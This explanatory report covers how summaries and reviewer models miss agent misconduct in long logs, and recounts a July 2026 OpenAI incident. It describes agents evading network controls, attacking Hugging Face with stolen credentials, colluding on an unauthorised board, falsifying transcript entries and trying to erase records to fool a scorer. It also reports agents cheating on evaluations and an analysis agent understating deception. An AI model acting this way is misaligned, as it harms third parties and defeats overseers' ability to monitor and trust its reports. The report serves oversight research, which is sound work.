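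These results matter to an investigator judging intent. An agent that emails an outsider after compaction may no longer have the rule in its context, and its later messages may describe the email as ordinary work. Before calling the act deliberate, the investigator needs to check what the agent's context contained when it sent the email.

### Position, repetition and length

Wang and colleagues then measured what makes a summary more likely to keep a detail. They inserted 15 user instructions into long histories of chat, tool use and web research, and checked whether the summaries contained them. On average the summaries kept 17 per cent. GPT-5.4-mini kept the most, but its rate ranged from 98 per cent in its best setting to 6.7 per cent in its worst. The researchers also tested 126 requirements that were already part of real software tasks, and no method kept more than 28.6 per cent of them.

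Summarizing models generally kept an instruction more often when it came late in the history. Wang and colleagues attribute this to late details being closest to the request to summarize, which comes at the end. Log length also had a large effect. With one set of agent logs, retention was about 90 per cent for histories of 10,000 tokens and fell steadily as they grew towards 100,000, while the summaries stayed about the same length.

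Repetition helped too, although the benefit levelled off after about 30 mentions. This is the closest these experiments come to measuring rarity, and it suggests that a detail mentioned once is more likely to be left out. If an agent reads a file only once, near the start of a long run, that action is both early and rare. But the experiments tracked instructions, and a summarizer may treat actions differently.

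Repeated compaction increases the losses. In *The Compaction Cliff in Long-Running AI Agent Memory* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 compacted 20 real agent configurations using Claude Code's compaction prompt. It kept 53 per cent of the safety rules after one round and 10 per cent after five. If every rule had been equally likely to be lost in every round, about 4 per cent would have remained after five, so some rules were probably more likely to survive than others.

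In *Context Compaction Theory*, Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues (2026) tested something closer to a log query. They gave Claude Opus 4.8 a list of 15,000 web addresses, had Anthropic's compaction service shorten it, and asked whether particular addresses had been on the list. They told the service in advance to expect such questions. Half of the 200 questions in each run were about addresses from the list.

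| | Listed addresses missed | Unlisted addresses wrongly confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Compacted, run 1 | 97% | 4% |
| Compacted, run 2 | 79% | 28% |
| Compacted, run 3 | 63% | 48% |
| Full list in view | 4% | 0% |

By the calculation in the previous section, a null answer multiplies the earlier suspicion by 1.0 to 1.2 in the three compacted runs, so it gave no reassurance. With the full list in view, the factor is 0.04.

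The summaries were about 500 times smaller than the list, with less than one bit of storage per address. According to the lower bound that Tirmazi and colleagues cite, even a perfect method would get about a quarter of the questions wrong at that size. Opus 4.8 got about half wrong. A list of addresses is also a harsh test because nothing in it stands out. A summarizer looking for harm would have more reason to mention a private file than a random web address. For routine details, though, the result is a reason not to rely on a summary to answer questions that its writer had no room to prepare for.

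### Who writes the summary

The acting agent may write the summary itself, as with a closing message, or a separate model may write it for the overseers. Compaction falls somewhere between, since the agent's own model often writes the summary but under a separate instruction. An agent with something to hide could leave an act out of its own report, but it could influence a separate model's summary only through the log. The choice of writer still matters when nobody is hiding anything, but for different reasons.

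Chen separated the two roles by having three models act on one another's summaries. The table gives the share of episodes in which the agent broke a rule.

| Summary written by | DeepSeek as agent | GLM as agent | Claude as agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 93% | 53% | 33% |
| GLM | 13% | 7% | 7% |
| Claude | 60% | 53% | 47% |

Each figure comes from only 15 episodes, but the pattern is clear for GLM. As an agent, it seldom broke a rule when it worked from its own summary but broke one about half the time when another model had written the summary, so its good record came mostly from the summaries it wrote.

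A model can summarize its own work poorly. When Wang and colleagues had gpt-oss-120b compact research sessions that the same model had produced, it kept 8.4 per cent of the instructions. They got much better results when a small model read the user's messages one at a time and copied any standing instruction to a separate list. The list held between 90 and 95 per cent of the instructions, while ordinary summaries of the same histories kept between 1 and 12 per cent. Asking the summarizer to look for instructions also helped, but in the chat histories it still kept fewer than 40 per cent.

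Overseers should ask a separate model to look for the specific acts that concern them, giving it the log in pieces short enough to read closely. Anthropic's 98 per cent completeness rating is not comparable with the retention rates above, because it came from summaries written to judge harm, while those rates measure how many individual details were kept, whether or not anyone needed them. A summary written for a reviewer can even improve detection, but one written to help an agent continue its work may not mention a private file the agent no longer needs.

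### What an omission shows about intent

A missing detail is a fault only if it belonged in the summary. *OmitEHR* (2026), a method for checking summaries of hospital records, judges separately whether a sentence belongs and whether it is missing. It first uses clinicians' past summaries to estimate how likely a clinician would be to include the sentence, then checks whether the new summary covers it. Overseers of agents could similarly estimate whether a given kind of act belongs in a summary by measuring how often summaries of honest runs mention it.

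Omissions are hard to find because a summary contains no text to inspect where something is missing. In *COVERAGE-TRACE*, Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026) tested an automatic method that changes a fact in the source to see whether the summary depends on it. After they adjusted for the effect of rewording alone, the method scored between 0.59 and 0.62, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

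Suppose an overseer learns that an agent read a private file and didn't mention it in its report. Before seeing the report, the overseer put the chance that the agent was concealing the read at 1 per cent. An agent concealing the read would always leave it out, but an honest agent would also leave out an ordinary action about 91 per cent of the time, based on the average from Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich. The omission is therefore only 1.1 times as likely from a concealing agent as from an honest one, and the overseer's estimate rises from 1 per cent to 1.1 per cent.

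If honest agents mentioned reads of private files 95 per cent of the time, the same omission would be 20 times as likely from an agent concealing the read as from an honest one, and the estimated chance of concealment would rise to about 17 per cent. That estimate depends almost entirely on how often honest agents mention that kind of act. The rates measured so far are for ordinary actions, standing instructions and items on a list, and the rate for private files could be very different.

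Several omissions together are stronger evidence than one, but the evidence builds slowly when an honest agent leaves out 91 per cent of its reads. Such an agent would omit ten in a row more than a third of the time. The probability would fall below 5 per cent only after 31 in a row, even if each omission were independent. A long run might also have an innocent cause, such as a habit of never reporting file reads. Checking how often the agent reports reading ordinary files would help to rule this out. If it reported those reads at the usual rate but never mentioned the private files, the overseer would have a good reason to investigate.

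False statements can also be unintentional. *MCAIR* (2026), which studies reports that overstate what an agent completed, treats them as a mismatch between report and record "rather than as evidence of intentional deception". The agent that reported passing tests without running any made a false claim, but the log alone can't show whether it knew that.

An omission from a separate model's summary is even weaker evidence of log shaping, because the agent didn't choose what to leave out. To argue that the agent shaped its log, an overseer would have to show that the same summarizer usually mentions that kind of act when agents have no reason to hide it, and omits it more often when they do.

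## How well reviewers find misconduct in long agent records

Researchers measure a reviewer model's recall by testing it on runs where they already know what happened. The results depend on what the reviewer reads, how long the record is and how often the reviewer flags clean runs.

### A test in which summaries helped

In one test, hierarchical summarization, the two-pass method Anthropic uses, caught more misconduct than step-by-step review. In *Measuring Harmfulness of Computer-Using Agents*, Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2025) told nine models to carry out 52 harmful jobs, such as disabling a firewall, on a sandboxed computer. Four reviewer models then judged whether each job was malicious.

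Reviewers that followed each run step by step and could see the agent's reasoning flagged 77 per cent of the jobs on average. The researchers then tested hierarchical summarization with two of the reviewers on one agent's runs. Detection improved by up to 13 per cent, with the larger gain for Claude 4 Sonnet, the newer of the two. Claude 4 Sonnet had flagged 40 of that agent's 52 jobs without summaries, so it gained about five jobs if the 13 per cent is relative, or about seven if it means percentage points.

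Tian and colleagues think summaries help because a reviewer can see a pattern that no single action reveals. Copying photographs to another folder, for example, could be an ordinary backup or the first step in stealing them. But most runs finished within ten steps, so a summarizer had little to leave out. They also didn't test a reviewer that read each finished record in full, so the gain may have come from seeing the whole run at once rather than from summarizing it.

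The claim that stronger reviewers gain more rests on two models. In step-by-step review, newer models weren't consistently better, as these averages over the nine agents show:

| Reviewer | Saw actions, reasoning and instruction | Saw actions only |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 81% | 69% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 78% | 65% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 76% | 68% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 72% | 58% |

The two columns differ in more than the agent's reasoning. Reviewers in the first column also saw the malicious instruction, and their figures include jobs that the agent refused. They were therefore partly detecting a bad request, which wouldn't exist if an agent misbehaved on its own initiative.

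Tian and colleagues don't report a false alarm rate. They had written harmless versions of the jobs to study refusals, and could have shown those to the reviewers too. The models all date from 2025 or earlier, and the jobs were mostly single, blunt instructions. The results are encouraging for summaries of short runs, but the study can't show how well summaries work for overnight runs.

### Why recall needs a false alarm rate

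A reviewer can reach any recall by flagging enough runs. *trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) demonstrates this with a simulated customer-support desk. A fixed script handles each request correctly, and software then inserts one fault, such as paying a refund without checking that the customer is eligible. This gave 300 faulty runs and 100 clean ones, all with labels known in advance.

The last column of the table gives the number by which an overseer should multiply a small initial suspicion after a null answer. It is calculated with the method described earlier.

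| Reviewer | Recall | False alarms | Multiply suspicion by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger model, reading only the request and final reply | 61% | 33% | 0.58 |
| Larger model, checking every step | 86% | 0% | 0.14 |
| Smaller model, checking every step | 99% | 100% | no usable value |
| Eight fixed rules | 67% | 0% | 0.33 |

The smaller model had the best recall and was useless. It flagged every clean run, and the only three runs it passed were faulty.

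The reviewer that read only the final reply saw what an overseer would see when relying on an agent's closing message. Four of the six kinds of fault left the reply unchanged. The reviewer flagged between 34 and 76 per cent of those faults, depending on the kind, but it flagged the matching clean runs equally often because the text was identical. Mohammadi recommends subtracting the rate of flags on clean runs from the rate on faulty runs. Over all the faults with a matching clean run in the test, the difference was only 16 percentage points, a much better measure of this reviewer's ability than its 61 per cent recall.

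The reviewer that checked every step missed a different kind of fault, and many of its misses were invented promises to the customer. Each of these promises used one of four sentences. The reviewer flagged one of the sentences every time but caught only one of the 42 faults that used the other three. It could see the reply, but its instructions were about the steps. When Mohammadi showed the same model every step but asked only about the reply, it became worse at finding faults in the steps. The question a reviewer is asked therefore affects how many faults it finds, even when it has the full record.

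These were small models reading short, scripted runs, so the percentages won't carry over to current systems. The scripted runs were also tidier than real ones. Mohammadi later wrote an extra rule that caught all 50 faults of one kind and raised no alarms on the clean scripted runs, but it flagged 27 of 47 real agent runs that the original rules had passed. Overseers who measure false alarms should use records of their own agents' ordinary work.

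### Evidence scattered through a run

In the support-desk test, each faulty run contained one fault at a known step. In a longer run, a reviewer may have to connect an instruction near the beginning, a later result, and a command issued hours after the instruction. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tests whether reviewers can make such connections, using AgentMonBench, a benchmark built from software work.

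One part of it uses 100 real sessions from SWE-chat, the collection of coding sessions described earlier. In each, the user eventually objected to something the agent had decided. The reviewer model is given only the record before the objection, and has to identify the decision the user should have checked and point to the evidence. In one example, an agent's plan for cleaning up after a session risked deleting saved data the user wanted to keep. Human reviewers checked the reference answers and agreed on 93 of the 100.

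Eight models took the test, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Kimi K3. Given the ordinary record, they pointed to at least one correct piece of evidence in 34–55 per cent of sessions. When Sun and colleagues organised the same record into a graph of behaviours linked to their sources, the range rose to 37–61 per cent. Every model improved, by 3 to 12 percentage points.

This test used recent models and real sessions, so it is better evidence about current reviewers than either of the older tests. But even with help, the best reviewer found none of the relevant evidence in about two in five sessions. The test was harder in one way than a search for private file access, because reviewers had no specific question and had to work out which decision mattered. The sessions also contained disputed choices rather than misconduct, so a reviewer looking for theft or sabotage might do better.

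Sun and colleagues also built a controlled test by altering the behaviour of working software in 500 places. In one example, the altered code scored answers by similarity of meaning where the documentation required an exact match. Every alteration passed the project's existing tests, so an overseer who asked only whether the tests had passed would have received a truthful "yes" each time.

### What happens as records grow

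Even a single conspicuous act is harder to find in a longer record. In *Classifier Context Rot*, a study from the Anthropic Fellows Program, researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro transcripts containing dangerous actions. The instructions resembled those Anthropic uses for automated monitoring, and the researchers adjusted them until the models flagged fewer than 2 per cent of clean transcripts. The models missed the dangerous actions 2 to 30 times as often when the researchers added 800,000 tokens of harmless activity to the transcripts.

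With an increase of that size, a reviewer that missed 2 per cent of violations in short records would miss between 4 and 60 per cent in long ones. Testing it only on short records would still give a miss rate of 2 per cent.

Reviewing at several points during the run helped, because the reviewer sometimes saw the dangerous action soon after it happened. Reminding the reviewer after each tool call what to look for also helped with obvious actions, but not with subtler ones. More reasoning by the reviewer usually improved recall. Training an older model, GPT-4.1, on similar examples made it much better at finding those examples, but not reliably better at finding other dangerous actions.

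Some reviewers' performance drops much more than others' as sessions get longer. *The Oversight Gap* (2026) tested seven reviewers on sessions of 2 to 64 turns. Their average score declined smoothly with length, but two reviewers went from nearly perfect on short sessions to barely better than chance on long ones. Their short-session scores did not predict this drop, so overseers have to test their own reviewer on sessions as long as those their agents produce.

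Splitting a record into pieces, or summarizing it in passes, should reduce this problem because the reviewer reads less text at a time. But it can separate evidence that the reviewer needs to connect. The studies above measure the two problems on different records, so they can't show which matters more for a given system.

### CAISI's search for cheating

In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, Hamin and Edelman report what CAISI staff found when they searched the logs of past coding and cybersecurity tests for misconduct. CAISI had collected the logs for other purposes. Hamin and Edelman define cheating by its effect on the test, as any solution that exploits a gap between what the task was meant to measure and how it was built.

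In CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025), three reviewer models read each transcript with a rubric of known kinds of cheating, examples of what did and didn't count, the agent's score and information about the intended solution. They gave each suspected case a confidence from 1 to 10 and cited the supporting messages. CAISI reported cases with an average confidence of at least 5, and people confirmed every successful case.

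Successful cheating was rare. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, agents looked up a later version of the code in 0.1 per cent of logs and passed by gaming the tests in another 0.2 per cent. The highest rate was 4.8 per cent, on an internal set of security tasks where agents crashed a server without using the intended weakness. Hamin and Edelman present all the rates as lower bounds, and CAISI warns that its tool may have missed cases.

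The rates on SWE-bench Verified correspond to seven cases in about 2,500 runs. A reviewer who read 100 of those runs, chosen at random, would have had about a one-in-four chance of seeing any of them. This supports the warning in CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* that spot checks may not catch infrequent behaviour.

Attempts were much more common than successes. Every model tried to guess the secret answer to at least one of 40 hacking puzzles, and none succeeded. An overseer who asked whether any agent had solved a puzzle by guessing would correctly be told no, but would not learn how often agents tried. In the private file example, the query should cover refused attempts to read the file as well as successful reads.

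CAISI's staff deliberately had the reviewer models flag too much at first, such as any internet search, then read the results and narrowed the rules. They found unclear rules by looking at transcripts on which the reviewers disagreed, and they kept people's decisions to test later versions.

CAISI also found that combining several reviewers reduced the effect of occasional errors by any one of them. Mohammadi, however, found no measurable gain from taking a majority vote over three answers from the same model. The results may differ because CAISI used three models, while three answers from one model tend to contain the same mistakes. Agreement between models is still weak evidence that they are right. Pilditch and colleagues warn that model-based scanners can be overconfident, and they recommend checking the results against independent expert labels.

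CAISI's reviewers were significantly more reliable when they had information about the intended solution, because they stopped flagging legitimate methods that merely looked odd. Most companies won't have such information for open-ended work, but they could give the reviewer a list of the files, accounts and websites that the job requires. CAISI's reviewers also raised fewer false alarms after staff rewrote vague task instructions, which suggests that the list would help.

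### Cheating without instructions

UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports a similar search with newer models, none of which were told to cheat. The tasks required agents to break into simulated systems within set limits. A reviewer model read each agent's reasoning and actions and looked for steps outside those limits. Every model it checked tried to cheat in some runs. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, the rates ranged from 7.8 per cent of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1 per cent for GPT-5.4.

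UK AISI estimated its reviewer's miss rate from cases that staff had found by hand, and it treats the results as lower bounds. These cases, like the employee reports that OpenAI used, may be the easy ones to find, so the true miss rates could be noticeably higher.

Asking the agents about their actions could not replace reading the record. The agents didn't consistently acknowledge their attempts, and they described those attempts as wrong less than half the time. Some seemed to think the action was allowed, so a denial could be an honest mistake. Their visible reasoning often didn't mention the cheating either. Claude Opus 4.7 rarely wrote any reasoning for the action in question, because it decides for each action how much to write. A reviewer that searches only for stated bad intentions would miss such cases, even though the agent may have hidden nothing.

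### Whether agents write for their readers

These searches show that agents break rules without being told to, and that reviewers can find at least some of the cases. They don't show that the agents tried to hide anything. In one of CAISI's transcripts, o3 announced that it would download the official fix for the bug it was supposed to solve, then did so openly.

Concealment mostly appears in tests where researchers ask for it, and some agents in those tests have completed a side task without being flagged. This shows that some agents can hide what they do, but it is a poor guide to how often they would, because an agent that hasn't been told to hide anything may never develop a motive to. The tests could also underestimate the danger, because an agent that had practised concealment might be better at it than one following an unfamiliar instruction.

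To test for log shaping, researchers would have to vary what agents believe about who will read their logs. No published experiment appears to compare agents that expect reviewers to read only a summary with agents that expect them to read the full log.

A fairly simple experiment could test whether agents shape their logs to hide violations from a summarizer. Researchers could give two groups of agents the same tasks, telling one group that overseers will read a summary and the other that they will read the full transcript. The same summarizer would then process every run, and people or software with access to the full record would determine which runs contained violations. If agents do shape their logs, the summaries should include a smaller share of the violations from the group that expected a summary. Researchers would also have to check whether the two groups committed different violations,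 since an agent that expects a full reading may behave better.

A smaller effect would require a larger experiment. Suppose the summarizer normally keeps 80 per cent of violations. Researchers would need about 25 violations in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall to 40 per cent, and about 290 to have the same chance of detecting a fall to 70 per cent. At the cheating rates that UK AISI found, collecting 290 violations would take roughly 2,000 to 3,700 runs per group. A large developer or a government institute could afford this, but a small research team probably couldn't.

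An easier first step would be to search existing transcripts for agents that mention who will read their logs. Dubois and colleagues have released a scanner that labels whether an agent suspects it is in a test, and whether the suspicion appears only in its reasoning. A similar scanner could look for remarks about logs, summaries or monitoring. Finding agents that planned around a summary would be strong evidence of intent. Finding none would be much weaker evidence that intent was absent, because UK AISI's agents often broke the rules without writing any reasoning about it.

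## The July 2026 OpenAI incident and the records investigators had to read

During a security incident at OpenAI in July 2026, agents wrote about who would read their logs. They expected an automated scorer, and some tried to change what it would see. The investigators who later studied the incident were in an overseer's position, because they had far more text than they could read and had to rely on a model's summaries of it.

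OpenAI had been testing how well GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model could attack software. In the test, ExploitGym, each agent must break into a target program through one specified weakness and return a piece of secret data, the flag, as proof. According to OpenAI, agents began to get around the controls on their internet access on 8 July, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into production systems at Hugging Face, an online repository of AI models and datasets. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart posted over 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July and disclosed the incident two days later. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) pointed out that the company learned of the breach a week after it happened.

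OpenAI then gave three outside researchers access to its records for a total of six days. Two came from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. In their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) answer seven agreed questions about the agents' conduct up to 13 July. Their remit did not include the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards. OpenAI could redact non-public information from the report, but the researchers state that, apart from what they note in the text, it removed nothing important to their conclusions.

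### What the agents wanted to change

ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of its targets cannot be broken into through the specified weakness. Agents given these targets looked for other ways to pass. Within hours of setting up the message board, they could work out the correct flags without breaking into anything, but they were wary of submitting them. They had concluded from a paper about ExploitGym that a scorer would read each transcript and fail any agent that had obtained its flag in the wrong way.

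OpenAI had not deployed this check. As Wijk and colleagues understand it, agents could have submitted the flags they had worked out and received full marks. A mistaken belief about oversight was therefore enough to give them a motive to tamper. Keeping the details of monitoring secret may not remove that motive, because agents can act on a guess.

The investigators had a model check every transcript for signs that the agent wanted to tamper with its record, and it found clear interest in at least 20 per cent. Earlier estimates of about 50 per cent used looser criteria and also counted some other kinds of tampering with the scorer. Neither figure applies to OpenAI's agents in general, because the company had launched tens of thousands of agents in these tests and the investigators mostly had transcripts from those that found the message board, where cheating was the main topic.

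At least 96 transcripts, or about 7 per cent, contained falsified entries, in which the recorded output was not what the agent's command should have produced. All the cases the investigators saw were small tests and easy to spot. This was record tampering rather than log shaping, and Wijk and colleagues describe no attempt to get a true entry past a summarizer.

Agents also sought to remove earlier entries showing how they had obtained their flags, but the investigators saw no case in which this worked. Some agents edited logs they could reach, although they usually understood that a scorer would probably rely on a different copy. The edits did not affect the transcripts that the investigators later read, because OpenAI's software had recorded those separately.

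Expecting a scorer also influenced what agents did. Some warned newcomers not to look at the flag for their own task, because it would then appear in their transcripts. An agent that took this advice kept its record cleaner by not looking, rather than by hiding that it had looked.

The agents seemed much less worried about their visible reasoning, even though a scorer with the full transcript could have read that too. A search for agents that manipulated their reasoning to fool the scorer found no evidence of it. Wijk and colleagues are unsure why, but suggest that the agents may have learned not to worry because OpenAI tries to avoid training on visible reasoning, or may have taken their idea of the scorer from the ExploitGym paper. Agents often wrote down their plans to deceive the scorer, and these remarks are the main evidence of their motive.

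In every case the investigators saw, the agent's stated reason for altering a transcript was to deceive the scorer, not a person. Agents often reasoned about getting past automated security checks, but only rarely and weakly about avoiding detection by people. This is poor evidence that agents want to mislead human overseers, but better evidence that they want to mislead reviewer models, because they imagined the scorer as a model that would read their transcripts and report whether they had broken a rule.

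### Six days and 1,300 transcripts

The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them several million tokens long. If the average were five million tokens, a person reading 250 words a minute would need more than 150 years of full-time work to read them all. Wijk and colleagues delegated most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which they call analysis agents. The team estimates that this used about $400,000 in API credits (prepaid use of OpenAI's models), which OpenAI provided for free. That is roughly $300 per transcript, although the credits also covered analysis of the message board.

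They ran twelve searches, or sweeps, over the full set, each looking for one kind of behaviour, such as deceiving people or trying to alert them. GPT-5.6 Sol read every transcript in sections and listed the entries that matched, explaining each one and rating its importance from 1 to 5. An analysis agent then read the highest-rated entries and a random sample of the others, went back to some of the transcripts, and wrote up its conclusions. The investigators worked from these documents and also read selected passages of the transcripts.

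The random sample came from entries that the sweep had already flagged, so it could not show what the sweep had missed. The investigators also read some randomly chosen transcript passages but did not report a miss rate based on them.

The analysis agents produced well over a thousand pages of summaries, which would take one person more than 33 hours to read at two minutes a page. Wijk and colleagues say that the documents were often hard to understand and often didn't highlight the most important findings. They did not have time to read and use much of the final analysis for three of the twelve sweeps. For one of these, which covered attempts to evade security checks, they relied on examples from an earlier version of the sweep.

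Searching for deception in general was a poor substitute for searching for transcript tampering. An early sweep for deception missed the falsified entries. The investigators found them on their third visit, during follow-up work on that sweep, after they had already submitted two versions of their report to OpenAI. They then wrote a sweep specifically about transcript tampering, and further analysis of its results produced the 96 cases.

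Even the specific sweep missed several cases that the investigators knew about from other sources, including one by the agent that had started the message board. They think the sweep missed them mainly because the falsification was complex and took place partly in background processes that were hard for the model to follow. Gaps in the transcripts may also have hidden some cases. They therefore expect the true share of altered transcripts to be somewhat higher than 7 per cent.

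How much higher is unclear, because they give no recall figure for the sweep. Agents announced successful tests on the message board, so the investigators could have listed those agents and counted how many were among the 96. Like other tests on undisguised cases, this would have given only a rough upper limit on the sweep's recall.

Other errors affected the findings in different ways:

- An analysis agent left a large amount of data out of an early draft of a chart, and the investigators did not notice for some time.
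- Another reported differences between two sets of transcripts that it had made up.
- A model that sorted the agents' messages by topic could not reliably tell plans to alter transcripts from plans to trick the scorer directly, so the investigators merged the two categories.
- The sweep for agents that considered alerting a person returned ten hits, of which only three to six were real. None of those agents went on to alert anyone.

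Wijk and colleagues expect that their report contains other errors. They believe a competent human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of them, but that the investigation would have been completely infeasible in the time available without AI.

Wijk and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Sol as a reviewer, although it was also one of the models under investigation. It accounted for about 5 per cent of the agents in the attack, and the research model for nearly all the rest. The investigators did not notice any analysis agent lying, but they are not confident that they would have detected it. They also point out that reading the transcripts could have made GPT-5.6 Sol think more about colluding with other agents. All the reviewer models they name came from OpenAI, so a model from another developer would have been a useful second reader.

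### A misleading write-up

During the attack, an agent used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to a private Hugging Face repository and presented it as a routine diagnostic test. An analysis agent's write-up mentioned the act but did not make clear that it was malicious and deceptive. Wijk and colleagues call this account "substantially misleading".

They then had a second analysis agent review the episode. The first analysis agent's account was already too mild, but the second replied that it might have overstated the concern, because the agent under review had approval from the other agents on the message board. It added that, as far as the agent under review knew, the repository's owner might have approved too.

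Wijk and colleagues have no specific evidence that either analysis agent understated the deception on purpose. They found that GPT-5.6 Sol often uncritically adopted the perspective of the agent whose transcript it was reading. They worry that its summaries may have made the agents' reasoning look too innocent and their achievements too impressive.

In another episode, an agent considered an option because it would look less suspicious. An analysis agent argued that the agent was thinking of an automated filter, not a person, and this mild reading may well be right. But if a reviewer tends towards the mild reading in every doubtful case, its errors won't cancel out over a thousand transcripts, and the agents will seem less deceptive than they were.

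The agent addressed its misleading description of the change to Hugging Face, and nothing suggests that it wrote the description with OpenAI's log readers in mind. But the episode matters for log shaping because an agent might not need to predict which details a summarizer will omit if the summarizer tends to accept the agent's own account of its actions. Describing a harmful act in ordinary terms could be enough, and an agent might do that out of habit. The evidence is one documented example and a general impression, since the investigators did not count how often it happened. Researchers could measure the effect by giving a summarizer the same actions with honest and with misleading descriptions.

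The episode also shows that a review can lose information between stages. The sweep for deception of people found malicious changes with innocent descriptions. Someone who searched only the later write-up for deception might have found nothing, even though a search of the sweep's entries could have found these changes.

People can lose information in the same way, without any agent having to conceal it. On 27 June, a security tool alerted OpenAI to unusual network activity. Staff traced it to an ExploitGym test in which agents were using an earlier improvised message board, and the on-call team advised that the test did not need to stop. More than a week later, while the company was repairing damage from a related outage, the leaders responsible for incident response were still unaware of the board's existence and significance.

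### Tracing messages back to transcripts

The investigators also needed to know how much of the agents' activity was missing from the transcripts. They had a copy of the message board, so they could pick messages at random and look for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. The share they found would indicate how complete their collection of transcripts was.

On the investigators' second visit, this check exposed a serious gap in their collection of about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. In a random sample of 100 messages, 15 concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the investigators could trace only three of those to a transcript. OpenAI later searched more thoroughly and traced six of the 15. It also repeated the check with about 300 messages that were clearly about the attack and traced 25 per cent. Overall, it estimated that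 the collection held roughly 30 per cent of the relevant activity.

OpenAI responded with 1,196 transcripts, some of which the investigators already had. It had selected them with a simple search for the message board's name in the two models' ExploitGym runs between 7 and 13 July. The investigators then drew another 100 messages at random from the same week, excluding pieces of files. An analysis agent searched for the exact action that had written each message and tried other methods if the first search failed.

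| Result of the search | Messages out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Found the agent and the action that wrote the message | 93 |
| Found the agent, or an agent whose script posted the message, but not the action | 6 |
| Found neither | 1 |

The investigators could link 99 of the 100 messages to an agent in their collection, so they believe those agents were responsible for well over 95 per cent of the activity on the board. They found the action itself in the transcripts for 93 of the messages, so they believe the transcripts contain only a bit over 90 per cent of the activity. The figures differ because a transcript can have gaps. If an agent posted ten messages and its transcript broke off after the ninth, the collection would include the agent but only nine of its ten posts.

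Most of the gaps had an ordinary explanation. Three of the messages came after the agent's transcript ended, and two came from periods lost when the agent's environment restarted. A separate calculation suggested that restarts had removed 3 to 4 per cent of the agents' activity, which fits the result. The breakdown of the six cases in the middle row adds up to seven, so one of the counts must be wrong, but an error of one does not change the conclusions.

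One failure in 100 messages is compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with a true share anywhere from about 95 per cent to nearly 100, so "well over 95" is a little stronger than the sample alone supports. The range for the share of activity is about 86 to 97 per cent. The result also depends on an analysis agent, which could make the collection look less complete than it was by missing an action, or more complete by matching a message to the wrong agent.

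A larger problem is that both sets of records were chosen using the same message board. OpenAI had selected the transcripts by searching for the board's name, and the investigators drew their test messages from the board itself, so an agent that never used it could not appear in either set. An estimate based on two searches of summaries alone has the same weakness. Agents did communicate in other places. OpenAI estimated that the main board held at least 95 per cent of the unauthorised messages on the software service that hosted it, and the investigators' sweeps suggested that little relevant communication took place elsewhere. These findings are reassuring, but the random sample did not test them.

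The sample also could not show whether the entries in a transcript were true. A transcript might contain the action that posted a message and still have a falsified entry a few lines later. The check could detect one kind of tampering, in which an agent hid the act of posting, because the board would then hold a message with no matching action. Only two of the 100 messages had a missing action that was unexplained, and one of those had a likely author. Hidden posting was therefore rare, if it happened at all, although a sample of this size can't exclude a rate of several per cent.

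The board was not an independent record either, because the agents wrote to it. They sometimes tried to edit or delete messages. The investigators did not see them succeed and thought the agents had little reason to make such changes. But agents had gained administrator access to the system that hosted the board by 19 July, and OpenAI made its copy the next day. Hugging Face had its own logs, which this check did not use.

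### Could larger tampering have gone unnoticed?

Wijk and colleagues can't rule out that some agents falsified their records on a larger scale, because successful tampering might leave no evidence. They doubt it for two main reasons. The tests they saw fell far short of tampering that removes all evidence of itself, and if an agent had got that far, they would expect to find cases of intermediate severity. They also saw no messages on the board reporting such a success.

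The first argument depends on how likely the sweep was to detect intermediate cases. If there were ten and the sweep had a 30 per cent chance of finding each one, it would miss all ten about 3 per cent of the time, so finding none would be strong evidence. With only a 5 per cent chance of finding each one, it would miss all ten about 60 per cent of the time. Nobody measured the sweep's detection rate, and the sweep missed even some of the simple tests. The calculation also assumes that each miss is independent, which is doubtful because the agents shared their tools.

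On 9 July an agent posted the first widely used method for falsifying entries, and by the morning of 11 July agents had developed much more capable ones. An agent could have moved from tests to serious use within hours, leaving few intermediate cases behind.

However, an agent had to prepare before it could falsify an entry, and its transcript showed the preparations. A false entry would therefore usually follow a true one that revealed what the agent was doing. This makes complete concealment harder than the gap argument implies. A better sweep would look for the preparations, because a reviewer that finds them can treat everything afterwards as unreliable without having to recognise the false output.

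The lack of message board posts reporting a way to fool the scorer is also fairly good evidence that no agent found one. Agents shared discoveries freely, often with no benefit to their own task, and nearly a hundred of them reproduced falsification tests that others had posted. Many were looking for a way to fool the scorer, so news of one would probably have spread quickly. But Wijk and colleagues admit that they did not search thoroughly for such messages, and at least one agent seems to have considered keeping a different method off the board in case other agents' use of it led someone to block it. Searching the roughly 63,000 messages for claims of success would be an easy way to test the argument.

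The board also provides evidence about attempts to erase earlier transcript entries. A successful attempt could have removed its own evidence from the transcript, so finding no successes there proves little. But erasing the transcript would not have affected the messages on the board, where agents reported a long series of failures. Wijk and colleagues are therefore relatively confident that no attempt of this kind had succeeded by 13 July.

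The evidence is weakest for the period shortly before an agent submitted its answer, when a false entry would have been most useful. A large share of the agents never reached that point because they stopped at the same time early on 12 July, probably when some outside process ended their runs. This makes widespread use of false entries less likely. But the investigators did not closely study what the remaining agents did when they submitted, and some transcripts are missing their final part.

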